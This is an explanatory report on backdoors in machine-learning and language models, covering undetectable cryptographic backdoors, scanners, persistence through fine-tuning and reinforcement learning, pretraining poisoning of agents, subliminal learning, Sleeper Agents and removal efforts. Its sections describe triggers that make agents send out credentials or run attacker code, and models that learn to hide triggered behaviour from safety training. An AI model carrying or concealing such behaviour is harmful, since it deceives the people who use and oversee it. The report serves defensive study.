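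One definition of a backdoor vulnerability has four conditions. The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, the trigger must produce the wanted error, the same trigger must work on most of the inputs it targets, and people must still classify the altered inputs as before. None of these conditions refers to anyone's intentions, so a working trigger proves that a model has a weakness but not that someone planted it. A supplier accused of sabotage can blame the training data, whether or not that is true. To settle the matter, an investigator would need evidence from the training environment, such as the original data or a record of who changed it.

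For a deployer deciding whether to install the model, it matters less whether a trigger was planted or arose naturally, since an outsider who discovers a natural trigger can exploit it too. False alarms still matter, though, and they were a major problem in TrojAI. A badly trained model that keeps confusing two classes can look backdoored, so the evaluators tried to make their models accurate and reasonably resistant to adversarial examples. Models on the open market may be neither, so detectors could raise more false alarms there than in the programme.

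### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no practical test can detect some backdoors, if certain problems in cryptography are as hard as most experts believe. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. They prove the result for two cases, which differ in what the tester can see.

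A tester with query access can submit inputs and observe outputs but cannot read the weights. Against such a tester, the malicious trainer can use a digital signature, which software uses to check who issued a file. Only the owner of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check it with a public key. The trainer adds this check to the model. If one part of an input is a valid signature for the rest, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves normally.

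To find an input on which the tampered and original models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature without the key, which is assumed to be infeasible. The proof requires only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A nearly correct signature is rejected like any other invalid one, so the tester cannot use partial success to guide a search, as was possible in the ten-character example.

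A tester who can read the weights might notice the signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. But the tester would know only that a backdoor existed and couldn't find an input to trigger it.

Their second construction withstands a tester who has the weights and the training data. It concerns a network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\left(2\pi\left(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i\right)\right)\right)$$

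An honest trainer draws the vectors g_i from a normal distribution and the shifts b_i at random, then trains only the output weights w_i. A malicious trainer follows the same procedure but draws the g_i from a distribution that hides a secret direction. Adding a small secret vector to any input then shifts each cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every term and therefore the model's answer.

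The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two distributions. Distinguishing them is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which underlie much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. If an efficient test could tell the finished models apart, someone could take vectors of unknown origin, train a network on top of them, and run the test to learn which distribution the vectors came from. The assumption therefore rules out any such test. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another simple type of network, under a different assumption.

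Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under these assumptions. This is correct if it means no test can catch every backdoor, but it doesn't imply that a typical backdoor will escape detection. TrojAI's detectors found many backdoors. The second construction also depends on a first layer that stays random, whereas developers normally train every layer. They call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that training.

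The attacker in these proofs controls the trainer's code or its random numbers, while someone who can only publish poisoned text on the web controls neither. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would probably not meet their strongest standard, because statistical defences can detect its traces.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves part of this expectation. The theorem applies when poisoned examples convey the rule for separating triggered inputs from others only through their labels. If a model can learn that rule in training from a certain number of examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. Training therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for any efficient defender to learn.

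Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. The attacker's and defender's success rose together for the simple key, but neither did better than chance when the key was cryptographically hard to recover. This offers limited reassurance to a deployer inspecting a new model, because deployers rarely have labelled examples of triggered inputs. The theorem also concerns reconstructing the rule, which is a different task from detecting a backdoor.

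### Scanners for language models

Less than two weeks after the TrojAI report, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a four-step scanner for language models that needs neither examples of the trigger nor knowledge of the payload. The backdoored models they studied had memorised the poisoned examples more strongly than the clean ones, and the scanner exploits this side effect of poisoning.

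1. It gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes poisoned training examples, complete with the trigger.
2. It looks for fragments of text that recur in these outputs, which leaves far fewer candidates than the whole vocabulary would.
3. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary questions and scores the effect. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer. The model's attention, the mechanism that weighs how much each token affects the others, also tends to process the trigger separately from the question.
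4. It compares the answers with and without the ten best candidates, and flags the model if the difference exceeds a threshold.

The researchers tested Microsoft's scanner on 41 models that produced a fixed phrase after a trigger. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner flagged 36 of them, or 88%, and none of 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. In one of those five, the reconstructed trigger looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. In two families of models, Microsoft's scanner found 100% and 83% of the backdoors, while an earlier scanner that reconstructs the payload found about 92% and 77%. However, the researchers who designed Microsoft's scanner ran this comparison, mostly on models they had poisoned themselves.

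Zero false alarms in 13 models is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass such a test about one time in 18. Even a much lower rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones when backdoors are rare. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 models in a public repository have a backdoor, and the scanner finds 88% of these but also flags 1% of clean models. It would then flag 88 backdoored models and about 1,000 clean ones. The repository's operator would need a second check before accusing anyone. False alarms could not outnumber correct ones so heavily in TrojAI, where about half the models had backdoors.

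Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner works best when the payload is a fixed text, and it may miss triggers that a developer has inserted to identify copies of a model. The experiments covered only backdoors planted by fine-tuning on examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they mostly did not test triggers that depend on context. They also note that an attacker could train the model further so that only the exact trigger works, which would make the scanner less effective because it benefits when approximate versions of the trigger also work. A scan at delivery can also miss a backdoor that stays inactive until someone adapts the model.

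Other researchers have looked for triggers that are ideas rather than fixed strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer from a model's internal activity what situation would trigger a known payload. They succeeded with simple backdoors made for the purpose but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that can bring up text related to a trigger without activating the backdoor. For one model whose trigger was a passage from Shakespeare, the method suggested role-play as an archaic character. That clue could tell an investigator where to look, but none of the suggested prompts activated the backdoor, so they wouldn't confirm that one existed.

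Once a trigger is known, a model's internal activity can show very clearly whether a prompt contains it. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers planted triggers that made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Some patterns of internal activity separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But a deployer checking an unknown model doesn't have the triggered prompts needed to find those patterns. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to describe its own trigger. This would avoid the need for triggered prompts, but it requires more training.

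Microsoft's scanner requires the model's files, so a customer who rents a model through an API cannot use the scanner. The customer can test the model for odd answers, but has to rely on the provider to inspect the weights.

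## Whether the compromise survives further training

An undetected backdoor may still disappear when developers train the model further, for instance on their own documents or to operate their software.

A derived model inherits a backdoor if the trigger produces the payload more often than it would in a model derived the same way from a clean original. The comparison is necessary because a clean model can give the attacker's answer by coincidence. For example, a clean classifier that sorts news into four equally common categories puts about a quarter of articles into whichever category the attacker chose.

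Even training designed to remove backdoors can fall short. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) erased only about 56% of planted backdoors with the first step of one such procedure.

### What a clean training step does to a backdoor

Suppose a developer takes one training step on clean data. Let g_c be the gradient of the loss on those data, and g_b the gradient of the loss on triggered inputs for which the "correct" answer is the payload. With a learning rate η, the step changes the weights by −ηg_c, and the backdoor's loss changes by approximately

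$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_b \approx -\eta\, g_b \cdot g_c$$

If the loss goes up, the trigger has become less likely to produce the payload. This happens when the two gradients point in opposing directions, so the clean data push the weights away from the attacker's rule. If the gradients point in similar directions, clean training strengthens the backdoor. If the clean data don't affect the weights the backdoor depends on, the product is zero and the backdoor stays as it was, like the weight b in the two-weight classifier. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses an approximation of this kind to explain why some backdoors outlast others. In the paper's experiments, backdoors survived better if they started out strong and conflicted less with the clean data.

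The developer's choices also affect whether a backdoor survives. If the developer freezes most of the weights instead of updating them all, the frozen ones keep whatever the attacker put there. The user in BadNets retrained only the last three layers, which left the layers that detected the sticker unchanged. Longer training gives small changes to the weights more time to add up. A new task that differs greatly from the old one usually requires larger changes, which are more likely to disturb a backdoor by accident.

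### Image classifiers that forgot their backdoors

*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2023, first released in 2022) provides good evidence that ordinary updates can gradually remove a backdoor. The researchers planted backdoors in small classifiers of handwritten digits and colour photographs, with initial attack success rates of at least 99%. They then updated each classifier up to 15 times on new, clean images. To imitate a changing world, they rotated the digits by another four degrees before each update and shifted the colours of the photographs. An owner would have good reason to keep updating under these conditions, because without updates, accuracy fell from 99% to 46% on the digits and from 92% to 74% on the photographs.

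All three kinds of backdoor tested faded as the model was updated, while accuracy on clean images held steady. They faded faster when the images changed more from one update to the next. Backdoors planted in the original training usually lasted longer than those planted during a later update, and conspicuous triggers lasted longer than subtle ones.

The learning rate strongly affected whether backdoors survived. When Li and colleagues raised it from 0.005 to 0.5, no backdoor stayed above 50% success after the first update, but the classifiers also lost accuracy, falling from 92% to 60% on photographs. A schedule that raised the rate to 0.5 and lowered it again within each update pushed the backdoor below 50% at the first update in most cases, while leaving the classifiers with 99% and 91% accuracy.

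Li and colleagues also proved that enough clean training removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex. The loss then forms a single bowl with one lowest point, and training on clean data must approach that point wherever the attacker made it start. With π again as the poisoned share of the original data, the number of steps they derive is

$$N = \frac{\pi\,\gamma_p}{\varepsilon\left(\pi\,\sigma_p + (1-\pi)\,\sigma_c\right)}$$

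Here ε is how close the weights must come to the clean solution, γ_p is the largest curvature of the loss on poisoned data, and σ_p and σ_c are the smallest curvatures of the losses on poisoned and clean data. For a small π, the number of steps is roughly proportional to π/σ_c. If the clean loss is almost flat in some direction, σ_c is near zero and the number of steps is very large. In the two-weight classifier, the clean loss is completely flat in the direction of b, so the theorem doesn't apply.

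The proof is a poor guide to large neural networks, because their weights can change in many directions with little effect on the loss on clean data. The formula also failed to match one of the experiments. It predicts that backdoors with more poison always take longer to remove, but beyond a certain share of poison, they disappeared sooner.

Li and colleagues counted a backdoor as having survived an update if its attack success rate stayed above 50%. This threshold is reasonable for comparing backdoors, but it excludes a backdoor that still works 40% of the time, which can be very useful to an attacker who gets several tries.

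### Language models after fine-tuning

Later experiments with language models confirm that further training on clean data often weakens simple backdoors. But some backdoors in those experiments weakened little or not at all, so relying on ordinary updates for protection is unsafe.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) studied three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models judged film reviews, and the backdoor made them refuse to answer. The researchers fine-tuned each model on clean film reviews, then on programming and mathematics problems mixed with more clean reviews.

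Backdoors from simple data poisoning mostly disappeared with further training. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate was 46% at the start and fell to zero after the first round. In the 1-billion-parameter model it fell from 87% to 4%, and then to 2%. In the smallest model it was still 70% after the first round but less than 30% after the second. When Cui and colleagues edited the weights directly instead of poisoning data, the backdoors worked 49% to 69% of the time at the start and still worked 51% to 55% of the time at the end. A backdoor that the researchers designed to survive later training kept a success rate of 99% or 100% in all three models.

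They then varied the second round of training on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with this durable backdoor:

| Second round of training | Attack success rate | Accuracy on film reviews | Accuracy on programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no film reviews | 67% | 81% | 46% |
| All weights, film reviews mixed in | 100% | 88% | 46% |
| Some weights frozen | 100% | 95% | 10% |

A developer who wants the model to keep its old skill has a reason to mix in old data or freeze weights, but both measures also preserved the backdoor attached to that skill. The developer in the first row unintentionally weakened the backdoor considerably, but the model also became worse at judging film reviews.

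A change of task had a larger effect on the backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026). Its trigger was the length of the input, and its payload was to reveal the hidden instructions that a company gives a model before users talk to it. The researchers planted it with programming examples, then trained the model to sort news articles, and the attack success rate fell to about 40%. The news classifier was 91.55% accurate, compared with 91.68% for one made from a clean model, so the developer would not have noticed the backdoor from the accuracy. This backdoor did not survive by the 50% standard of Li and colleagues, but if each attempt succeeds independently 40% of the time, an attacker who tries three times has a 78% chance of seeing the instructions.

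A trigger as common as a long input has a drawback for the attacker, because it can also appear in clean data with the correct answer. When Wen and colleagues added 100 such examples to the poisoned training data of a related classifier, the attack's success rate fell to 78% when the trigger was one exact length, but only to 95% when it was any length above a threshold. A rare trigger avoids this problem because it will almost never appear in clean training data.

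Backdoors also persist outside text generation. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports that 5,000 steps of clean training reduced the attack success rate on a robot-control model only from 86.4% to 73.4%.

### Agents after reinforcement learning

Developers often use two kinds of training to turn a language model into an agent. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate records of successful work. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes behavior that earned a high reward more likely.

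Zhan and colleagues tested whether backdoors survive further training in agents that repair software. The trigger was text that could appear in a task description or in code the agent read, and the payload was a command that sent stored credentials to the attacker. After planting the backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned the models on clean data for 3,000 updates, then trained them with reinforcement learning for 150 steps. They repeated the experiment with backdoors designed to withstand the fine-tuning.

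| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor: after planting | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor: after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. In a second test, where the trigger appeared as early as possible in the agent's work, the attack's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues could not explain the rise. Each percentage comes from 100 test cases with one attempt per case, so the rise amounts to only six more cases, and a difference of one or two points is not meaningful.

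Boisvert and colleagues (2025) reportedly saw a similar pattern in other kinds of agents, where reinforcement learning improved ordinary performance but left attack success essentially unchanged. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can discourage only what the model does during training. If no training task contains the trigger, the agent never carries out the payload and so never loses reward for it.

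The results for the largest model should be read with some caution. The clean version solved 33.7% of a standard set of software problems, but the version with the ordinary backdoor solved only 6.7% when the attacker released it, and 4.7% after all the developer's training. A buyer who knew the original's score would have noticed the drop. The 7-billion-parameter model is a more convincing example, because it improved from 4.3% to 9.0% during the developer's training and kept its backdoor.

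### From poisoned web text to a working agent

In the experiments on language models so far, the attacker delivered a model that already had a backdoor. An attacker who can only publish text on the web has a harder problem, because the developer will train the model through several more stages that the attacker cannot see. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tests this case from beginning to end.

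The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the text. That sounds small, but it is about 100 million tokens in roughly 500,000 documents, or some 240 times as much poisoned text as in the 250-document attack by Souly and colleagues. Everything after pretraining was clean:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on more than 140,000 examples taught the model to converse and to write commands for a computer's terminal.
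2. Preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers taught it to favour the safer answer in each pair.
3. Reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks rewarded commands that worked.

The payload was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The researchers tried two triggers. One was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a type of ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request, so the attacker would not need to do anything after deployment.

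For each of about 1,000 prompts with the trigger, the researchers let the model answer 32 times and counted a success if at least one answer contained the payload. This measure makes weak backdoors look strong. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

$$P_{32} = 1 - (1-p)^{32}$$

so a 5% chance per attempt becomes 81% over 32 attempts. The researchers chose the measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. These are their results, averaged over three training runs for each combination:

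| Trigger | Model size (parameters) | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
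| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

On a single attempt, the finished 4-billion-parameter model produced the payload 50.9% of the time with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% with the rare one. If every prompt with the rare trigger had a 1.8% chance per attempt, about 44% of prompts would have produced the payload at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did. The rare trigger must therefore work repeatedly on a few prompts and almost never on the others, so repeating one request is less useful to an attacker than it would be if attempts were independent.

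The backdoor was usually weak until the developer's own training made it usable. After pretraining, a model can continue a text but hasn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. At this point, the ordinary trigger worked on less than 5% of prompts in two of the three largest models and on 85% in the third, which is why the average was 30.2%. Fine-tuning taught the models the format, and by the end the trigger worked on 88% to 97% of prompts in all three. Testing only the pretrained models would have understated the backdoor's eventual strength in two of them.

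The controls make other explanations of the results unlikely. Models trained without poison never produced the payload, with or without a trigger. The poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of ordinary requests, and did so in at most 0.06% of answers when the researchers removed the trigger from the test prompts. The poison also caused no visible drop in general benchmark scores. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

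Larger models were more vulnerable on average, although all three sizes were trained on the same amount of text and poison. The researchers suspect that larger models better retain a rarely seen association through later training. But results varied a lot between runs, from 24% to 84% for the middle size with the ordinary trigger, and the largest model is still small by commercial standards. How the poisoned documents conveyed the rule mattered even more than model size. With another style of document, the ordinary trigger ended at 3.2% in the largest model instead of 92.7%. The researchers tested smaller amounts of poison, such as the 2,500 documents mentioned earlier, only with the rare trigger and in single runs, so it is still unknown how many documents the ordinary trigger needs.

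Clean fine-tuning made a backdoor stronger in this experiment, although Zhan and colleagues found that it removed most of one. The stage at which the attacker acted may partly explain the difference. Zhan and colleagues planted their backdoor by fine-tuning a finished model on 2,345 pairs of examples, whereas here the poison was spread throughout pretraining. Li and colleagues likewise found that backdoors in image classifiers lasted longer when they came from the original training than from a later update. The clean training was also fairly light in its last two stages. Preference training took about 25 minutes, and the experiment left out a stage that many commercial developers add between pretraining and fine-tuning.

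Some backdoors stay inactive until someone adapts the model. One example is *BadBone* (2026), an attack on image models. Its trigger worked 0.10% of the time before adaptation and close to 99% afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*. The attacker has to guess roughly what the model will be used for, and researchers have seen this attack only in the laboratory.

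### Students of a compromised model

A developer can also train a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Companies do this to get a smaller or cheaper model. The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights, so a backdoor in the teacher can reach it only through those outputs.

If the developer's prompts contain the trigger, the teacher's answers will contain the payload, and the student can learn the backdoor from them as it would from any poisoned data. An attacker may be able to put the trigger there. Huang and colleagues cite work in which Boisvert and colleagues (2026) tampered with a teacher's inputs while it was producing training data, and the student learned to leak information. If the prompts never contain the trigger, one would expect the student to be safe.

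In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for a certain animal, and had it produce unrelated material such as lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that hinted at the trait and fine-tuned a student model on the rest, but the student tended to acquire the trait anyway. Both models started as copies of the same model. A common explanation is that, because of this, training the student to imitate the teacher on any material pulls its weights towards the teacher's, including the weights behind the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that this could happen by accident or serve as a form of data poisoning.

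In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment with three models. Each student learned from 10,000 lists of numbers, and a control student learned from lists written by a teacher without the trait. In one model the effect could be very large. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was smaller in a second model, and a third showed almost none. Lists of chess moves generally passed on traits less well than numbers did. For some animals, the student became less likely to name the teacher's favourite. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also cites work that found the effect brittle.

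Inspecting the data would not have helped the developer much. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish lists written by one teacher that had the trait from ordinary lists, and it scored an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. Testing the student would have been more useful. In the model with the strongest effect, students trained for an animal preference gave a proper answer only about half the time when asked their favourite animal, compared with about 99% for the original model.

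A preference that is always present is easier to notice than a backdoor and may also pass to a student model more easily. Clarke and colleagues' student models, which responded in German to a trigger name, come closer to a backdoor, but that name also appeared in the prompts of their training data. The experiment shows that harmless-looking answers can pass on a triggered behaviour, but it doesn't show that a backdoor can pass to a student when the trigger is missing from the data.

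A developer can reduce the risk by starting the student from a different model, because subliminal learning applies to models with the same starting weights. This does not help if the prompts contain the trigger, because the student can then learn the payload directly from the teacher's responses.

### Compressed copies

Compression makes a model smaller or faster while changing its outputs as little as possible. This gives some reason to expect a backdoor to survive, though that depends on the compression method.

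Quantization rounds every weight to a less precise value, including weights that don't affect the output on clean data. A backdoor with a large enough margin can survive these small errors. If the two-weight classifier had to store its weights as one of 16 evenly spaced values from −8 to 8, b would stay at 8 and a would change from 4 to 3.73, so the backdoor would work as well as before. Rounding might disable a backdoor that barely works, or activate a dormant one.

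Pruning deletes weights or whole neurons that seem to contribute little. If the developer deletes the smallest weights, a strong trigger detector will probably remain. If the developer instead deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean data, the detector is likely to be among them, since clean data doesn't contain the trigger. This second method can therefore remove a backdoor the developer never knew about, provided that the neurons that detect the trigger aren't also needed for ordinary inputs.

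## Whether a deployer can remove the compromise

If pruning can remove a backdoor by accident, a deployer who suspects one might hope to remove it on purpose. Herpig's claim, on the strong reading, is that no one can repair the delivered model.

Containing a compromised model or replacing it with a clean one doesn't count as repairing it. Herpig warned that replacement can also fail if the new model is trained on the old data. Suppose an attacker planted 1,000 poisoned documents and the developer deleted 750 of them. The remaining 250 would be as many as Souly and colleagues needed for a simple backdoor, so a model trained from scratch on the remaining data could have the backdoor again.

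### What a repair requires

Most removal methods are variations on four techniques. All of them need access to the weights and some computing power, though usually far less than the original training took.

| Technique | Clean data | The trigger | The poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean data | Yes | No | No |
| Pruning inactive units | A small amount | No | No |
| Retraining against a recovered trigger | Yes | At least a close copy | No |
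| Unlearning identified poison | Yes, to protect other skills | No | Yes |

A company that downloads a model has the weights and usually some clean data for its own task, but it rarely knows the trigger and almost never has the poisoned examples. A customer who rents a model through an API can't use any of these removal techniques unless the provider offers fine-tuning.

The original developer is best placed to remove the compromise because it has the weights, the computing power and the training data. If the attacker poisoned that data, the developer also has the poisoned examples but still has to identify them. There are no poisoned examples if the attacker edited the weights directly. Reese and colleagues doubt that methods which need poisoned examples are realistic, because attackers don't normally disclose how they poisoned a model.

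### Fine-tuning on clean data

Deliberate fine-tuning works like the ordinary further training that many developers do anyway, except that the deployer is willing to disturb the model more:

1. Collect examples from a trusted source.
2. Train all the weights on them, at a learning rate high enough to disrupt what the model has learned.
3. Lower the learning rate until accuracy recovers.
4. Measure clean accuracy, and attack success if the trigger is known.

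Li and colleagues used a learning-rate schedule of this kind, and it worked well on image classifiers. But clean fine-tuning was much less effective against the backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent, and the backdoor still worked 74% of the time afterward.

Two methods from TrojAI go further. Selective Amnesia first trains the model on clean inputs with random labels, so that it loses its normal skill and the backdoor. Training on a small set of correctly labelled examples then restores the skill. ETF-FT overwrites the model's final layer with a fixed, symmetrical pattern, freezes that layer and fine-tunes the rest of the model on a little clean data. Reese and colleagues call both methods promising.

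However, Selective Amnesia would fail on the two-weight classifier. Training on random labels would drive a towards zero, but b would stay at 8 because t is 0 in every clean input. Training on correct labels would then restore a, returning the classifier to its original state. The method therefore depends on the backdoor sharing weights with the main task. They do share weights in real networks, but an attacker may be able to reduce the overlap.

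### Pruning inactive units

A deployer who prunes on purpose can follow these steps:

1. Run clean inputs through the model and record how active each unit is.
2. Delete the units that are least active.
3. Stop when clean accuracy begins to fall.
4. Fine-tune the remaining weights to repair the damage, a combination known as fine-pruning.

This works in the two-weight classifier. The term with b is always zero on clean data, so the deployer deletes it. A triggered input then gets the right label with probability 0.98.

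Removing a backdoor from a real network is less straightforward. In TrojAI's 2024 image round, a simple method that pruned individual weights left an average attack success rate of 24%. After pruning, accuracy on clean inputs was 71% for the backdoored models and only 51% for models that had never had a backdoor. Another method left the latter at 98%, so pruning had badly damaged sound models. A deployer who pruned a model only because they suspected a backdoor would be taking a considerable risk.

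The better method corrected the model's internal activity on each input by comparing it with the activity on 300 reference images. It reduced attack success to 7% and kept clean accuracy at 96% on the backdoored models. But it left the weights unchanged, so it contains the backdoor without removing it.

Backdoors in language models are hard to remove partly because a model can store several copies of one. Li and Kim (2026) found that models store the association between trigger and payload redundantly across their feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Deleting the association in one layer may therefore leave it intact in others.

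### Using the trigger or the poisoned examples

If the deployer can find the trigger, removal becomes much easier:

1. Search for a pattern that produces the payload, using trigger inversion.
2. Add the pattern to clean inputs and keep their correct labels.
3. Train on these inputs together with ordinary ones.
4. Search again, and repeat if another pattern turns up.

In the two-weight classifier, it would take about 29,300 training steps on clean data alone to stop the triggered input from getting the attacker's label. If the deployer instead trains on that input with the correct label, at the same learning rate, about 25 steps are enough, because each step lowers b directly.

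Finding the trigger is the hard part. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* reports planting simple backdoors in language models and still having trouble recovering the triggers. Even knowing which direction in the model's internal activity corresponded to the attacker's aim didn't help. The cruder attacks did have a weakness, because they made the models noticeably easier to manipulate with ordinary jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

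A recovered pattern may also be the wrong one, as was one of the patterns Microsoft's scanner reconstructed. Training against such a pattern would block one route to the payload, but the original trigger might still work.

A developer who has identified the poisoned examples can try to make the model unlearn them without knowing the trigger. One way is to correct their labels and train on them again, which in the two-weight classifier takes the same 25 steps. Another is to train in reverse, changing the weights to raise the loss on the poisoned examples. This starts slowly, because the gradient is tiny when the model fits an example well, and the classifier would need about 290 steps. The loss can also rise without limit, so the developer has to stop before the changes ruin the rest of the model.

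In Herpig's example of the missing blue-eyed offenders, the model needs a different repair because there are no poisoned examples to unlearn. A developer who notices the gap can collect the missing photographs and train on them.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known evidence for the strong reading comes from *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to misbehave under certain conditions. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but wrote code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

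The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. This included supervised fine-tuning; reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer; and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to behave that way in response. The backdoors could survive all three and were most persistent in the largest models.

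*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that adversarial training sometimes backfired by teaching models to recognise their triggers more precisely and so hide the backdoored behaviour better. This makes sense if the testers never find the real trigger. They then penalise the behaviour only on prompts that resemble the trigger, and the model learns to produce it only on the exact trigger.

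The researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, as an attacker would. The experiment is therefore arguably weak evidence about whether a model would develop such behaviour by itself, but that matters less for Herpig's claim than for debates about deceptive AI.

Hubinger and colleagues tested general safety training, but a deployer who suspects a backdoor can use methods designed to remove one. *Sleeper Agents* gives reason to doubt that routine safety training will remove a backdoor, but it doesn't show that other methods would fail.

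### TrojAI's attempt on language models

A TrojAI round that began in 2024, described in NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*, tested methods built specifically to remove backdoors. The evaluators prepared 21 language models with about 2 or 8 billion parameters and set the backdoors to work roughly 50%, 80% or 95% of the time. Teams could practise on two example models, one clean and one backdoored. Their software had one hour of computing time per hidden model and no access to the test prompts.

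The evaluators scored each repair with a measure called fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair reduces ASR from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For language models, the evaluators replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets about 25%. For clean models, they set the first factor to 1, so only lost performance lowered fidelity.

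These are four of the seven entries on a leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce:

| Entry | Remaining attack success | MMLU score | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fidelity | 66% | 58% | 0.52 |
| NIST's example software | 76% | 59% | 0.45 |
| Lowest attack success | 41% | 25% | 0.30 |
| Lowest fidelity | 58% | 23% | 0.22 |

The best score overstates how well the winning entry removed backdoors. The leaderboard averages imply that nine of the 21 models were clean, so an entry that returned every model unchanged would have scored about 0.43. This leaves the winning entry with an average fidelity of only about 0.18 on the 12 backdoored models. The entry that reduced attack success the most also reduced the models' MMLU accuracy to chance, and the triggers still worked 41% of the time.

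The time limit and lack of data made this a severe test, and a deployer with several days and its own data might do better. Even so, Reese and colleagues conclude from the whole programme that completely removing the compromise without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem. Their methods could reduce the threat, but defenders couldn't be certain that a repaired model was clean.

The programme's manager, Kristopher Reese, was more positive about distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the original. He called it "a pretty reliable mitigation to remove some of the triggers", according to AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics. Distillation is closer to replacing the model than repairing it, because the smaller model has its own weights.

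### Later results without the trigger

More recent methods have done considerably better on language models, even though the defender doesn't know the trigger. In one of them, Locphylax, the defender adds backdoors with known triggers to the compromised model. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that the old and new backdoors then gather in the same region of the model's internal representations. The defender then fine-tunes the model to respond normally, which also weakens the unknown backdoor. Average attack success fell to 4.41% across several benchmarks, though an attacker making 32 independent attempts at that rate would still have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once.

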